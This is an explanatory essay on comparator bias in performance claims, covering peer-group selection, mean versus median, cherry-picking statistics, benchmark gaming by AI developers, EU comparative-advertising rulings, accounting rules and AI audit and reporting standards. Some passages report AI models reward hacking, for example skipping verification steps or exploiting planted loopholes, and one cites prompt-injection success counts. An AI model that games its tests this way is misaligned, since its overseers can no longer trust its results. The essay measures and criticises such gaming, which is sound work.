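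The comparators' figures also need checking. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that people who present a new model usually choose its competitors, run the competitors' tests themselves and decide which benchmarks to report. Rerunning every model should make conditions more equal, but a badly set up competitor will score too low. They cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods, and 60 of those papers had understated how well the standard methods performed. Comparator bias, as defined here, doesn't cover this problem, because the competitors are the right ones but their scores are wrong. An outsider can catch it by looking up the scores others have reported for the same competitors.

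### One company and fifty companies

If the company had picked three of its six peers at random, it would have had a 5% chance of picking the most flattering group. That is weak evidence against a single company, even though many researchers treat 5% as the threshold for statistical significance. Honest companies don't pick peers at random, and if these three really are the most similar, an honest company would have named them every time.

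Critics can cherry-pick too. If 20 companies each choose at random from 20 possible peer groups, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will pick the most flattering group. A critic who checked all 20 and published only that case would be cherry-picking. Several years of the same list also don't count as several pieces of evidence. A company that never reviews its list has made only one choice, so the 1-in-8,000 chance of randomly picking the best of 20 groups three times in a row doesn't apply.

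Pooling many companies gives a much stronger test. In the six-peer example, exactly half of the 20 possible groups of three have a mean below the neutral average of all six peers, because whenever one group's mean is below it, the mean of the three peers left out is above it. If 50 such companies each chose a group at random, about 25 would have a group mean below their neutral average. The chance that 40 or more would is the same as the chance of getting at least 40 heads in 50 coin tosses, about 0.0000119, or 1 in 84,000.

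That figure assumes that the probability for each company is one half and that the companies choose independently, and either assumption could be wrong. With two peers instead of three, 8 of the 15 possible pairs, or 53%, are below the average of all six. Where a few members of an industry have very high values, as with executives' pay, small random groups will fall below the mean even more often. If the true probability were 60%, a count of 40 or more would happen about once in 455 cases. That would still be convincing, but an outsider should calculate the probability from the actual peers instead of assuming one half.

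The test can mislead more when the choices are not independent. Suppose that ten consultants each draw up the lists for five of the companies and treat all five clients alike. There are then only ten independent choices, so 40 flattering sets out of 50 amount to 8 out of 10. A result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 18 cases. A shared shock has a similar effect. If small companies have a bad year, every company that named small peers will have a flattering set, whatever its reasons for choosing them.

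Even a convincing result for the whole group doesn't show that any one company chose its peers to look good. If 30 of the 50 companies always pick flattering sets and the other 20 choose without regard to results, about half of those 20 will end up with flattering sets anyway, for a total of about 40. A quarter of those 40 would not have chosen their peers to look good, but the count doesn't show which ones. The same total could also arise if all 50 leaned slightly towards weak peers, each with an 80% chance of a flattering set.

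In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that test language models. They compared the models in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the test. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example, and they write that they don't know why researchers chose their models.

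Their audit also shows how missing data can affect the size of a pooled result. Many papers don't include test dates, so the audit relied on estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Both figures indicate that papers tend to test weaker models than the best available, but the pooled figure is about three times as large.

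### The mean and the median of five cheating rates

The choice between mean and median can determine the result of a comparison even when everyone agrees on what to include. Fakti.bg, citing Gray Swan's tracker, reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8%, 4.1%, 4.1%, 50.9% and 62.8% for five models. The mean is 24.5% and the median is 4.1%.

A developer whose model cheated in 20% of runs could truthfully call it better than average, even though it cheated more often than three of the five models and nearly five times as often as the median model.

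The claim also depends on which models are in the set. The earlier discussion of safety rankings included three more rates from the tracker: 1.1%, 8.0% and 18.6%. Adding them brings the set to eight models, lowers the mean to 18.8% and raises the median to about 6%, so the model at 20% is now worse than average by either measure. Its rank is more stable, since it does worse than three of five models in one set and six of eight in the other. News reports tend to pick models from both ends of a ranking, so neither set is likely to represent all 20 models that Gray Swan had tested for reward hacking.

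The median is not always the more honest choice. The company in the six-peer example would prefer the median because it beats the median in more of the possible peer groups. The mean is also the right figure for some questions. If each of the five models ran the same number of tasks, 24.5% of all runs would involve cheating, which a regulator might well want to know. An outsider who reports the mean, the median and the rank together leaves both sides little room to pick the figure that favors them.

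A 20% cheating rate also means different things on different tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploited shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates between 0 and 13.9%, so a rate of 20% would have been the highest on that test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran models through 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A developer could therefore pick a favourable cheating test as easily as favourable rivals.

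### Reporting every reasonable analysis

An outsider can run all the reasonable analyses and publish every result, rather than defend one analysis as the right one. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. A plot that sorts the results by size and shows the choices behind each one is called a specification curve. Readers can then see whether a claim holds in almost all of the analyses or depends on one choice.

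The table does this on a small scale for the six-peer example. For both kinds of average, it compares the company with all six peers and then with the remaining five as each peer is left out in turn.

| Peer left out | Company's lead over the mean (points) | Company's lead over the median (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.17 | −0.5 |
| The one that returned 2% | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| The one that returned 5% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
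| The one that returned 7% | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| The one that returned 10% | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| The one that returned 13% | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| The one that returned 18% | +0.6 | +1.0 |

The company is behind in 10 of the 14 analyses. Its position relative to its peers is uncertain and probably a little below the middle. But the published lead of 3.33 points is more than three times the best result in the table, so no single disputed peer can account for it.

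The 14 results all reuse the same six returns, so they are not independent, and 4 out of 14 is not the probability that the company is ahead. Someone who wants a particular answer can also add several near-copies of the analysis that gives it. Researchers should therefore justify each choice and leave out combinations that nobody would defend. For example, a comparison of Amazon's warehouses with an average made up mostly of Amazon's own sites might not belong in a multiverse about how Amazon compares with others.

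Repeating a calculation with different benchmarks or models can help separate solid results from fragile ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of AI capability and estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. In 100 repeat calculations with benchmarks dropped at random, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The paper also estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. That estimate was about fivefold a year when a key part of the calculation was based on one family of models, and twentyfold with another. Reporting only the central estimate of sixfold would hide how much the result depends on the choice of family.

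### A reporter who selects the data

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) analyzes mathematically what happens when the person reporting a result can choose the data. The reporter wants to show that a new algorithm beats an old one, so they test both on many datasets and publish only some of the results, all of them accurate.

Suppose the new algorithm is no better, and its lead varies around zero from dataset to dataset. With one dataset, the reporter has a 5% chance of a lead that passes the usual significance test. With *n* datasets to choose from, the chance that at least one lead passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for 5 datasets and 92% for 50.

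Komiyama and Maehara prove that requiring a reporter to publish results on more datasets can make false claims easier, because an average over more results needs a smaller lead to count as significant. Measured in standard deviations, the required lead is 1.645 divided by the square root of the number of published datasets. A reporter who publishes the best one of three results has an average lead of about 0.85 and needs 1.645, so the false claim usually fails. A reporter who publishes the best ten of thirty has an average lead of a little over 1 and needs only 0.52. The problem persists as long as the reporter can leave out more than half of the results. A long list of peers or benchmarks therefore doesn't protect readers unless they know how many others the company considered.

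One remedy is to assume that the reporter published only its best results, and to check whether they are better than such selection alone would produce. This requires knowing how many datasets the reporter could choose from, which outsiders seldom do. The test would also reject real but modest improvements from honest reporters.

Komiyama and Maehara prefer to bring in an inspector, who draws a fresh random sample from the same population after the report comes out. The inspector then compares the two averages, again in standard deviations:

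z = (reporter's mean − inspector's mean) ÷ √(1/reporter's sample size + 1/inspector's sample size)

A value above 1.645 counts as evidence of biased selection, though an honest reporter has a 5% chance of getting one. The reporter also has to claim some minimum improvement, since no inspector could reliably detect a tiny bias.

One experiment compared two standard methods of sorting cases into categories, gradient boosting and logistic regression, on 66 real datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average. But by publishing only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, a reporter could "show" the opposite with a p-value of 0.0026, meaning that so large a lead would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good and the selection fair. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

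That success rate applies to the most extreme selection possible. If the reporter's choice raised the average by only one standard deviation, an inspector with five datasets on each side would expect a z of 1.58 and miss the bias slightly more than half the time. With 20 on each side, the inspector would catch it about 94% of the time, assuming both samples vary as much as the population does.

As a warning, Dau and colleagues invented a "novel" way of comparing series of measurements, such as heartbeats, and reported that it beat a standard method on all 20 of the datasets they showed. Their method threw away the first quarter of every series and then applied the standard method. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it reduced errors by at least one percentage point on only 19, and a random selection of 20 would have included four or five of those.

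Every number in their mock report is true. They note that an outsider reading such a paper can't tell whether the researchers chose the subset fairly before seeing any results. An inspector could tell in this case because the archive is public and anyone can run both methods on the rest of it. For peer groups, an inspector doesn't need a sample because the returns of every listed company are available. Some studies of executive pay apply the same idea by simulating hundreds of alternative peer groups. Each test of an AI model can be expensive, so running a random handful of the tests a developer left out would be more practical than running them all.

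### The Rosetta Stone test of AI developers

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that AI developers as a group select favourable benchmarks or train for them. If developers do this, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they report than on those they ignore.

To compare models that took different tests, the researchers gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

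score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The main analysis covers 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

To test for gaming, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, because those without reported scores tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks to compare with ten others. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so both estimates had to share one benchmark as a fixed point. The researchers repeated the calculation with different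 benchmarks as the fixed point.

On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimised-for benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the overall rate of 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each fixed point and measured the gap each time. The p-values, the share of random splits with a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

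This is useful evidence against the idea that published AI benchmarks are mostly a product of gaming. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a fairly large effect. If random gaps follow a bell curve and the test counts only those in the suspected direction, the gap needed to reach about 0.26 units to be significant. Developers could therefore have gained several months' worth of apparent progress through gaming without the test detecting it. The observed gap was in the direction gaming would produce, so the result is compatible with either a modest amount of gaming or none.

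The definition of "optimized-for" also counts a benchmark for every developer if any one of them has reported it. Ho and colleagues found elsewhere in their study that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If each developer publishes the benchmarks that suit its own models, one developer's advantage on a benchmark can cancel another's disadvantage when the analysis averages over all models. Analyzing each developer separately, using only the benchmarks it reported, would test for selective reporting more directly, but with even less data.

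The data may also exclude some of the clearest cases of gaming, because the researchers mostly left out models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, including the many special software set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring general capability. The test also omits older benchmarks, which developers have had longer to train for.

Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its five authors. The code is public, so others can repeat the test with different definitions. Almost all the benchmarks measure what models can do, so the result has little bearing on whether developers choose favourable safety tests.

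### What an outsider needs, and what stays hidden

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the company publishes. The table lists the most important data.

| Data | What an outsider can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Selection criteria and every candidate that meets them | Whether the company left out inconvenient peers |
| Results for each peer or test, not only the average | Whether the mean and the median agree |
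| Hours, miles or tasks, divided by difficulty | Whether the lead survives standardisation |
| Earlier reports, with the date of each choice | Whether the company changed the set after seeing results |
| Model version, test date and settings | Whether the models ran under equal conditions |
| The number of tests run, including unpublished ones | How much selection could have produced by itself |

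Old filings supply much of this information for mutual funds and return graphs. AI tests are often harder to reconstruct. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among those on reasoning models, which can spend extra computation on a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. People outside the companies wrote most of these papers, so poor records aren't only a corporate problem.

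Independent testers can help by publishing data that others may reuse. Gray Swan (2026) releases its tracker's results under a licence that allows anyone to examine and cite them. An outsider can recalculate averages and rankings from such results, but would need the private test questions to check the scores.

Unpublished results are the largest gap in what outsiders can check. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and omit the rest. Readers cannot tell from the published scores whether a developer ran five tests or fifty, though running fifty gives it far more opportunity to select favorable results.

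Sometimes the scores in a comparison come from different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 in 2025 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could be accurate for the model that produced it, even though no single model could match the whole table. Anyone with access to the released model could rerun the benchmarks and find lower scores, but without an insider's account like LeCun's, they would have trouble telling a switch of models from a difference in settings.

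Motive is even harder to establish from results. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company switches to a more flattering comparison group right after a bad year and the new group contradicts the company's stated criteria. But to show that somebody tried all 20 groups and kept the most flattering, they would need the company's drafts, emails or spreadsheets, which usually come out only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or a whistleblower.

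## Reporting rules and audits that limit the choice

Outsiders depend on what a company publishes, but regulators, courts and standard-setters can make it publish more or limit its choice of comparisons. They can require it to disclose its comparison set, keep the set constant, use a prescribed one, or let an independent party check the comparison.

| Limit | What it prevents | How a flattering comparison can still meet it |
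|---|---|---|
| Disclose the set | Claims to beat unnamed "peers" | The company openly names weak peers |
| Keep it constant | A switch to weaker peers after a bad year | The set was flattering from the start |
| Prescribe it | Picking peers by their results | The company picks the measure or the period, or adds a second set of its own |
| Have it checked | False figures and wrong arithmetic | The checker confirms the figures but doesn't review the choice of set |

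Two of the earlier cases show these gaps. The bias in how companies chose pay peers did not fall in the first years after they had to name those peers. US funds must now show a broad market index, but they can still add a narrower one they choose themselves.

### Changed measures in company accounts

In accounting, "comparatives" are a company's own figures for the previous period, shown beside the current ones. Under international standards, a company that moves an item from one line of its accounts to another normally has to move the previous period's figure too, so that each line covers the same items in both periods.

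Companies also publish measures that the standards don't define, such as profit before "one-off" costs. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2015) calls these alternative performance measures and issued guidelines on them for listed companies. Under the guidelines, which IAS Plus summarises in *ESMA publishes final guidelines on alternative performance measures* (2015), a company should show each measure for earlier periods as well and keep its definition the same over time. It should redefine a measure only in exceptional circumstances, and then it has to explain the change and why the new version is reliable and more relevant, and restate the earlier figures. A company that drops a measure should explain why it is no longer relevant.

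Suppose a company's profit after restructuring costs falls from €100 million last year to €95 million this year. Those costs were €12 million last year and €15 million this year. The company then decides to report profit without them.

| Definition of profit | Last year (€m) | This year (€m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| New, with last year's figure left as it was | 100 | 110 | +10% |
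| New, with last year's figure restated | 112 | 110 | −2% |

Restating last year's figure removes the false growth. But the new definition still makes the fall look smaller than the old one did, so the choice of definition matters even when the company follows the rule exactly. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA Report on EU Issuers' Use of Alternative Performance Measures*, ESMA found in December 2019 that most companies had not complied with the guidelines.

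A new accounting standard, IFRS 18, makes some of this binding. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (ESMA, 2026), though companies may adopt it earlier. It covers "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses publicly to present its management's view of performance. The company must put them all in a single note to its accounts. If it changes, adds or drops one, it must explain the change, its effects and the reasons for it, and restate the earlier figures unless that is impracticable. Auditors will have to cover the note because it is part of the financial statements.

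Both sets of rules cover financial measures, mostly in comparison with the company's own past. A company that says its profit margin "beat the sector average" may have to explain how it calculated the margin, but the rules contain little about which companies make up the sector. They don't cover injury rates, crash rates or AI test scores.

### What a financial auditor checks

An auditor's opinion covers a company's financial statements and their notes, though readers may assume it covers the whole annual report. Companies usually make claims about peers in the narrative part. International auditing standards require the auditor to read that part and consider whether it conflicts materially with the accounts or with what the auditor learned during the audit, but not to give an opinion on its other content. EU law goes a little further by also requiring the auditor to state whether the management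 report is consistent with the accounts and meets the legal requirements for such a report.

A company might write "Our sales grew by 8%, compared with 4.7% at our peers" after choosing three peers and leaving out three that grew faster. An auditor should notice if the company's accounts show growth of 6%. But the 4.7% comes from other companies' accounts, and an ordinary audit doesn't require the auditor to ask why the company chose those peers. The auditor would have to object to a peer figure they knew to be false, but would probably accept a true figure for a flattering set of peers.

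### Price comparisons between supermarkets

Advertising law deals more directly with the choice of comparison set. EU law defines comparative advertising as advertising that identifies a competitor or its products, openly or by implication. To be legal, the advertising must meet several conditions, including that it doesn't mislead, compares goods that meet the same needs, and objectively compares features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". The EU's Court of Justice interprets these conditions, and national courts apply them to the facts.

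In *Lidl Belgium GmbH & Co. KG v Etablissementen Franz Colruyt NV* (2006), the European Court of Justice considered a letter that the Belgian supermarket chain Colruyt sent customers in January 2004. Colruyt wrote that a family spending €100 a week in its shops had saved between €366 and €1,129 in 2003 (7 to 22% of its yearly spending) compared with other supermarkets, and between €155 and €293 (3 to 6%) compared with discounters and wholesalers such as Lidl. Colruyt had calculated the savings from the prices of a large sample of products. Lidl complained that the letter didn't identify the products, applied the result of a sample to Colruyt's whole range, and treated rivals as a group.

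The Court allowed chains to compare whole selections of products, as long as each product has a comparable counterpart in the rival's selection. It also held that the advertisement doesn't have to list every product and price, since that could make such advertising unworkable. But an advertiser that leaves out these details must tell readers where and how they can readily examine them, even if it is ready to prove the claim in court later.

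A claim about general price levels based on a sample may mislead, the Court held, if the advertisement does any of three things:

- It doesn't reveal that the comparison covered only a sample.
- It neither identifies the details of the comparison nor tells readers where to find them.
- It gives one range of savings for a group of rivals, without each rival's price level and the saving against it.

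Someone who shopped at Delhaize, one of the supermarkets in Colruyt's first group, couldn't tell from the letter whether switching would save €366 or three times as much. An average over several rivals also hides the difference from each one, in other industries as well as supermarkets. The Court left it to the Brussels court to decide whether Colruyt's advertisements had these faults.

Colruyt also made a subtler choice when it weighted each price in its index by how much of the product its own customers bought. Suppose coffee costs €4 at shop A and €6 at shop B, while cheese costs €6 at A and €4 at B. Customers tend to buy more of whatever is cheap where they shop.

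| Basket | Cost at shop A | Cost at shop B |
|---|---|---|
| A's customers: 3 coffees, 1 cheese | €18 | €22 |
| B's customers: 1 coffee, 3 cheeses | €22 | €18 |

Both shops can truthfully tell their own customers that they save €4. Colruyt's weights are suitable for measuring what its existing customers saved, but they would overstate the saving for a Lidl customer who switched and kept buying the same things. This is the same exposure-mix problem as with road miles. The Court held that the advertising should count as misleading if a significant number of customers decided to buy in the mistaken belief that they would save the stated amount whatever they bought. It didn't rule on the weights themselves.

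Colruyt's letter also stated that an independent body had certified the index. The certificate may well have been sound, but a Delhaize customer couldn't use it to find out which end of the range applied to them. In *Lidl v Vierzon Distribution* (2010), the European Court of Justice held that a comparison of hand-picked products may mislead if a significant number of customers may decide to buy because they wrongly believe the products reflect how the advertiser's general price level compares with the competitor's.

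### Large shops against small ones

In December 2012 the French chain Carrefour launched a television campaign that compared its prices for 500 leading brand products with those of competitors, including Intermarché. It promised to refund twice the difference to anyone who found a lower price. From the second advertisement on, the comparison with Intermarché used only hypermarkets for Carrefour and only smaller supermarkets for Intermarché, although both chains had shops of several sizes. The word "Super" appeared in smaller letters under Intermarché's name. Carrefour stated in small print on its website's home page that the guarantee applied only in its larger shops.

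In an invented example, the same basket of goods costs €100 in chain A's hypermarkets and €106 in its supermarkets, while chain B charges €99 and €105 respectively. Chain A is €1 more expensive in both kinds of shop, but it looks €5 cheaper if it compares its hypermarkets with B's supermarkets. If B's hypermarkets are the neutral comparison set, the comparator bias is €105 − €99, or €6 in A's favour.

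Intermarché's parent company, ITM, sued for €3 million. The Paris commercial court awarded it €800,000 in 2014 and banned the advertising, and Carrefour appealed. The appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether a chain may compare prices in shops of different sizes. The Court ruled in *Carrefour Hypermarchés SAS v ITM Alimentaire International SASU* (2017) that it may, because the law does not require the shops to be alike and such comparisons can be useful to consumers. But if both chains have shops of various sizes and the advertiser compares its larger ones with a rival's smaller ones, the advertising is liable to be unlawful unless the advertisement itself clearly tells consumers so. The Court again left the final decision on the facts to the national court.

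The two judgments are largely compatible. In *Colruyt*, the full list of products could appear elsewhere, provided the advertisement indicated where. In *Carrefour*, the difference in size had to be in the advertisement because the comparison would very probably mislead without it. A similar rule for AI developers would let them keep hundreds of test results in the system card but require them to state on the launch page any fact that changes the meaning of the headline, such as a difference in test harness.

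It is less clear whether existing law already requires this. "Safer than our previous model" does not identify a competitor, so the conditions for comparative advertising don't apply to it, and "safer than average" may not identify one either. The EU's general rules on misleading consumers still apply to commercial claims, including those that deceive "even if the information is factually correct". But a court might not treat a 200-page technical report as advertising, and developers often put their most careful comparisons in such reports.

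### Comparators in AI reporting standards

AI developers have no accounting standard for their test results, but researchers have proposed some. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. They wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The criteria for comparisons with people are quite demanding:

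- how many people took the test, their qualifications, and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had, what tools they could use, and what motivated them to do well

A developer without a human baseline must explain why, offer another comparison, and state that comparison's main uncertainties. The model report itself must include all of this, even if an earlier paper already does. This rule resembles the one in *Carrefour*.

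Full disclosure matters here because the most favorable baseline depends on what the developer wants to prove. The model in the earlier example outscores doctoral students on laboratory questions but doesn't outscore specialists. Its developer would prefer the students as the baseline when advertising the model's skill, and the specialists when arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. STREAM lets the developer use either group as long as it describes the group it uses, so readers can at least see which one it chose.

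STREAM also warns that gains can add up unnoticed when the comparison models keep improving, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". Yet it allows developers whose models are not at the frontier to use a comparison with a stronger model as an alternative baseline. The EU's code of practice sets stricter conditions for its reference models.

To limit what developers can choose after seeing the results, STREAM calls for them to state which scores would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability, and whether they set those scores before running the test. They also have to report results under other important test conditions, or state that they didn't test any. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet it even if the tests or conclusions are badly flawed. It also applies to only one kind of test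 in one area of risk, so it doesn't govern a general claim that a model is safer.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results from many sources and links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it. The system shows which settings are missing, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores for the same model differ between reporters or test set-ups. A reader could use it to spot a table that mixes scores from different test harnesses.

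The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a result for a given model on a given benchmark, so readers had no other score to compare it with. Where more than one organisation had reported, the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Where both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, while the developers had filled in none.

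Reuel and colleagues think evaluators should settle baselines, among other things, before a test. However, the cards don't directly record decisions that leave no trace in published documents, such as commitments made before a test, and leave those to pre-registration. Evaluators also don't have to fill in every field. A developer could therefore supply perfect settings for the four rivals it beat and omit the two it lost to, and the cards would correctly show that the published scores were comparable.

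### What AI audits would have to cover

An outside auditor could look at what the developer left out, if the audit's terms allow it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from business accounting between an audit, which checks whether a company's statements are accurate, and assurance, which also examines the process that produced them. Other writers use the two words differently. An audit in this sense could confirm that a new model failed 3% of a set of tests and the old one failed 19%. Someone would have to examine the process to find out who picked the old model as the comparator, when, and which other comparisons they had already tried.

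Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts about the method. They report that it found problems specific to each system. Neither trial involved a claim to be safer than a rival, so the method's value for such claims is still a guess. But interviewing decision-makers seems a promising way to learn how they chose a comparison set.

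The scope of a legally required audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, the audit covers only the comparisons in the framework. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a rival whose weak safeguards it cites, so an auditor checking compliance would have to examine that comparison whenever OpenAI relied on it. The same auditor could ignore the claim that GPT-6 Astra was "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is not a commitment under the framework.

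The distinction matters for Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor laws of 2026. An auditor required to check whether a developer complies with its own framework would not check most of the developer's claims that its model is safer than another, but an auditor required to check its public safety statements would. A developer that mentioned a clean compliance audit on the same page as an unchecked comparison could even make the comparison more persuasive.

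California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. This rule doesn't depend on an audit, and it might well cover a comparison that is true but misleading. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it usually wouldn't cover claims about ordinary harms, such as bad health advice.

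Developers have also promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, who might see tests that a company ran but didn't publish. This would help most with comparisons between a company's own models, since full tests of a rival's model would still need the rival's consent. The evaluators could limit comparative claims only if they were allowed to review the wording of launch announcements and publish their objections.

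### A model disclosure

None of these rules specifies what a developer should write when it claims that one model is safer than another. The following example uses an invented company and invented figures.

> Model C resists prompt injection better than Model B, which it replaces, and about as well as Model A, the model before that. Of 2,000 attacks on each model, 80 succeeded against Model C, 180 against Model B and 84 against Model A. The difference between C and A could be due to chance. We have not compared Model C with other companies' models. We compare every new model with our last two, a rule we published before testing began. Our previous report compared the new model only with the one before it. An outside group wrote the attacks without access to any of the three models. We ran them all in June with the same settings and with our outer filters switched off, so customers should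 see fewer successful attacks. Across nine safety tests, Model C did better than Model B on six, worse on two and about the same on one. All nine results are in section 4 of the system card. An independent laboratory repeated the prompt-injection test and confirmed the counts, but it did not review our choice of tests.

A developer could fit this on a launch page, and the people who ran the tests already have most of the information. The sentence about Model A changes the reader's impression the most. Without it, the company could truthfully report that successful attacks had fallen by more than half and leave out that Model B had been a step backwards. The company still chose which nine tests to run and which one to put first, so a reader who cares more about self-harm than prompt injection would need to look at section 4.
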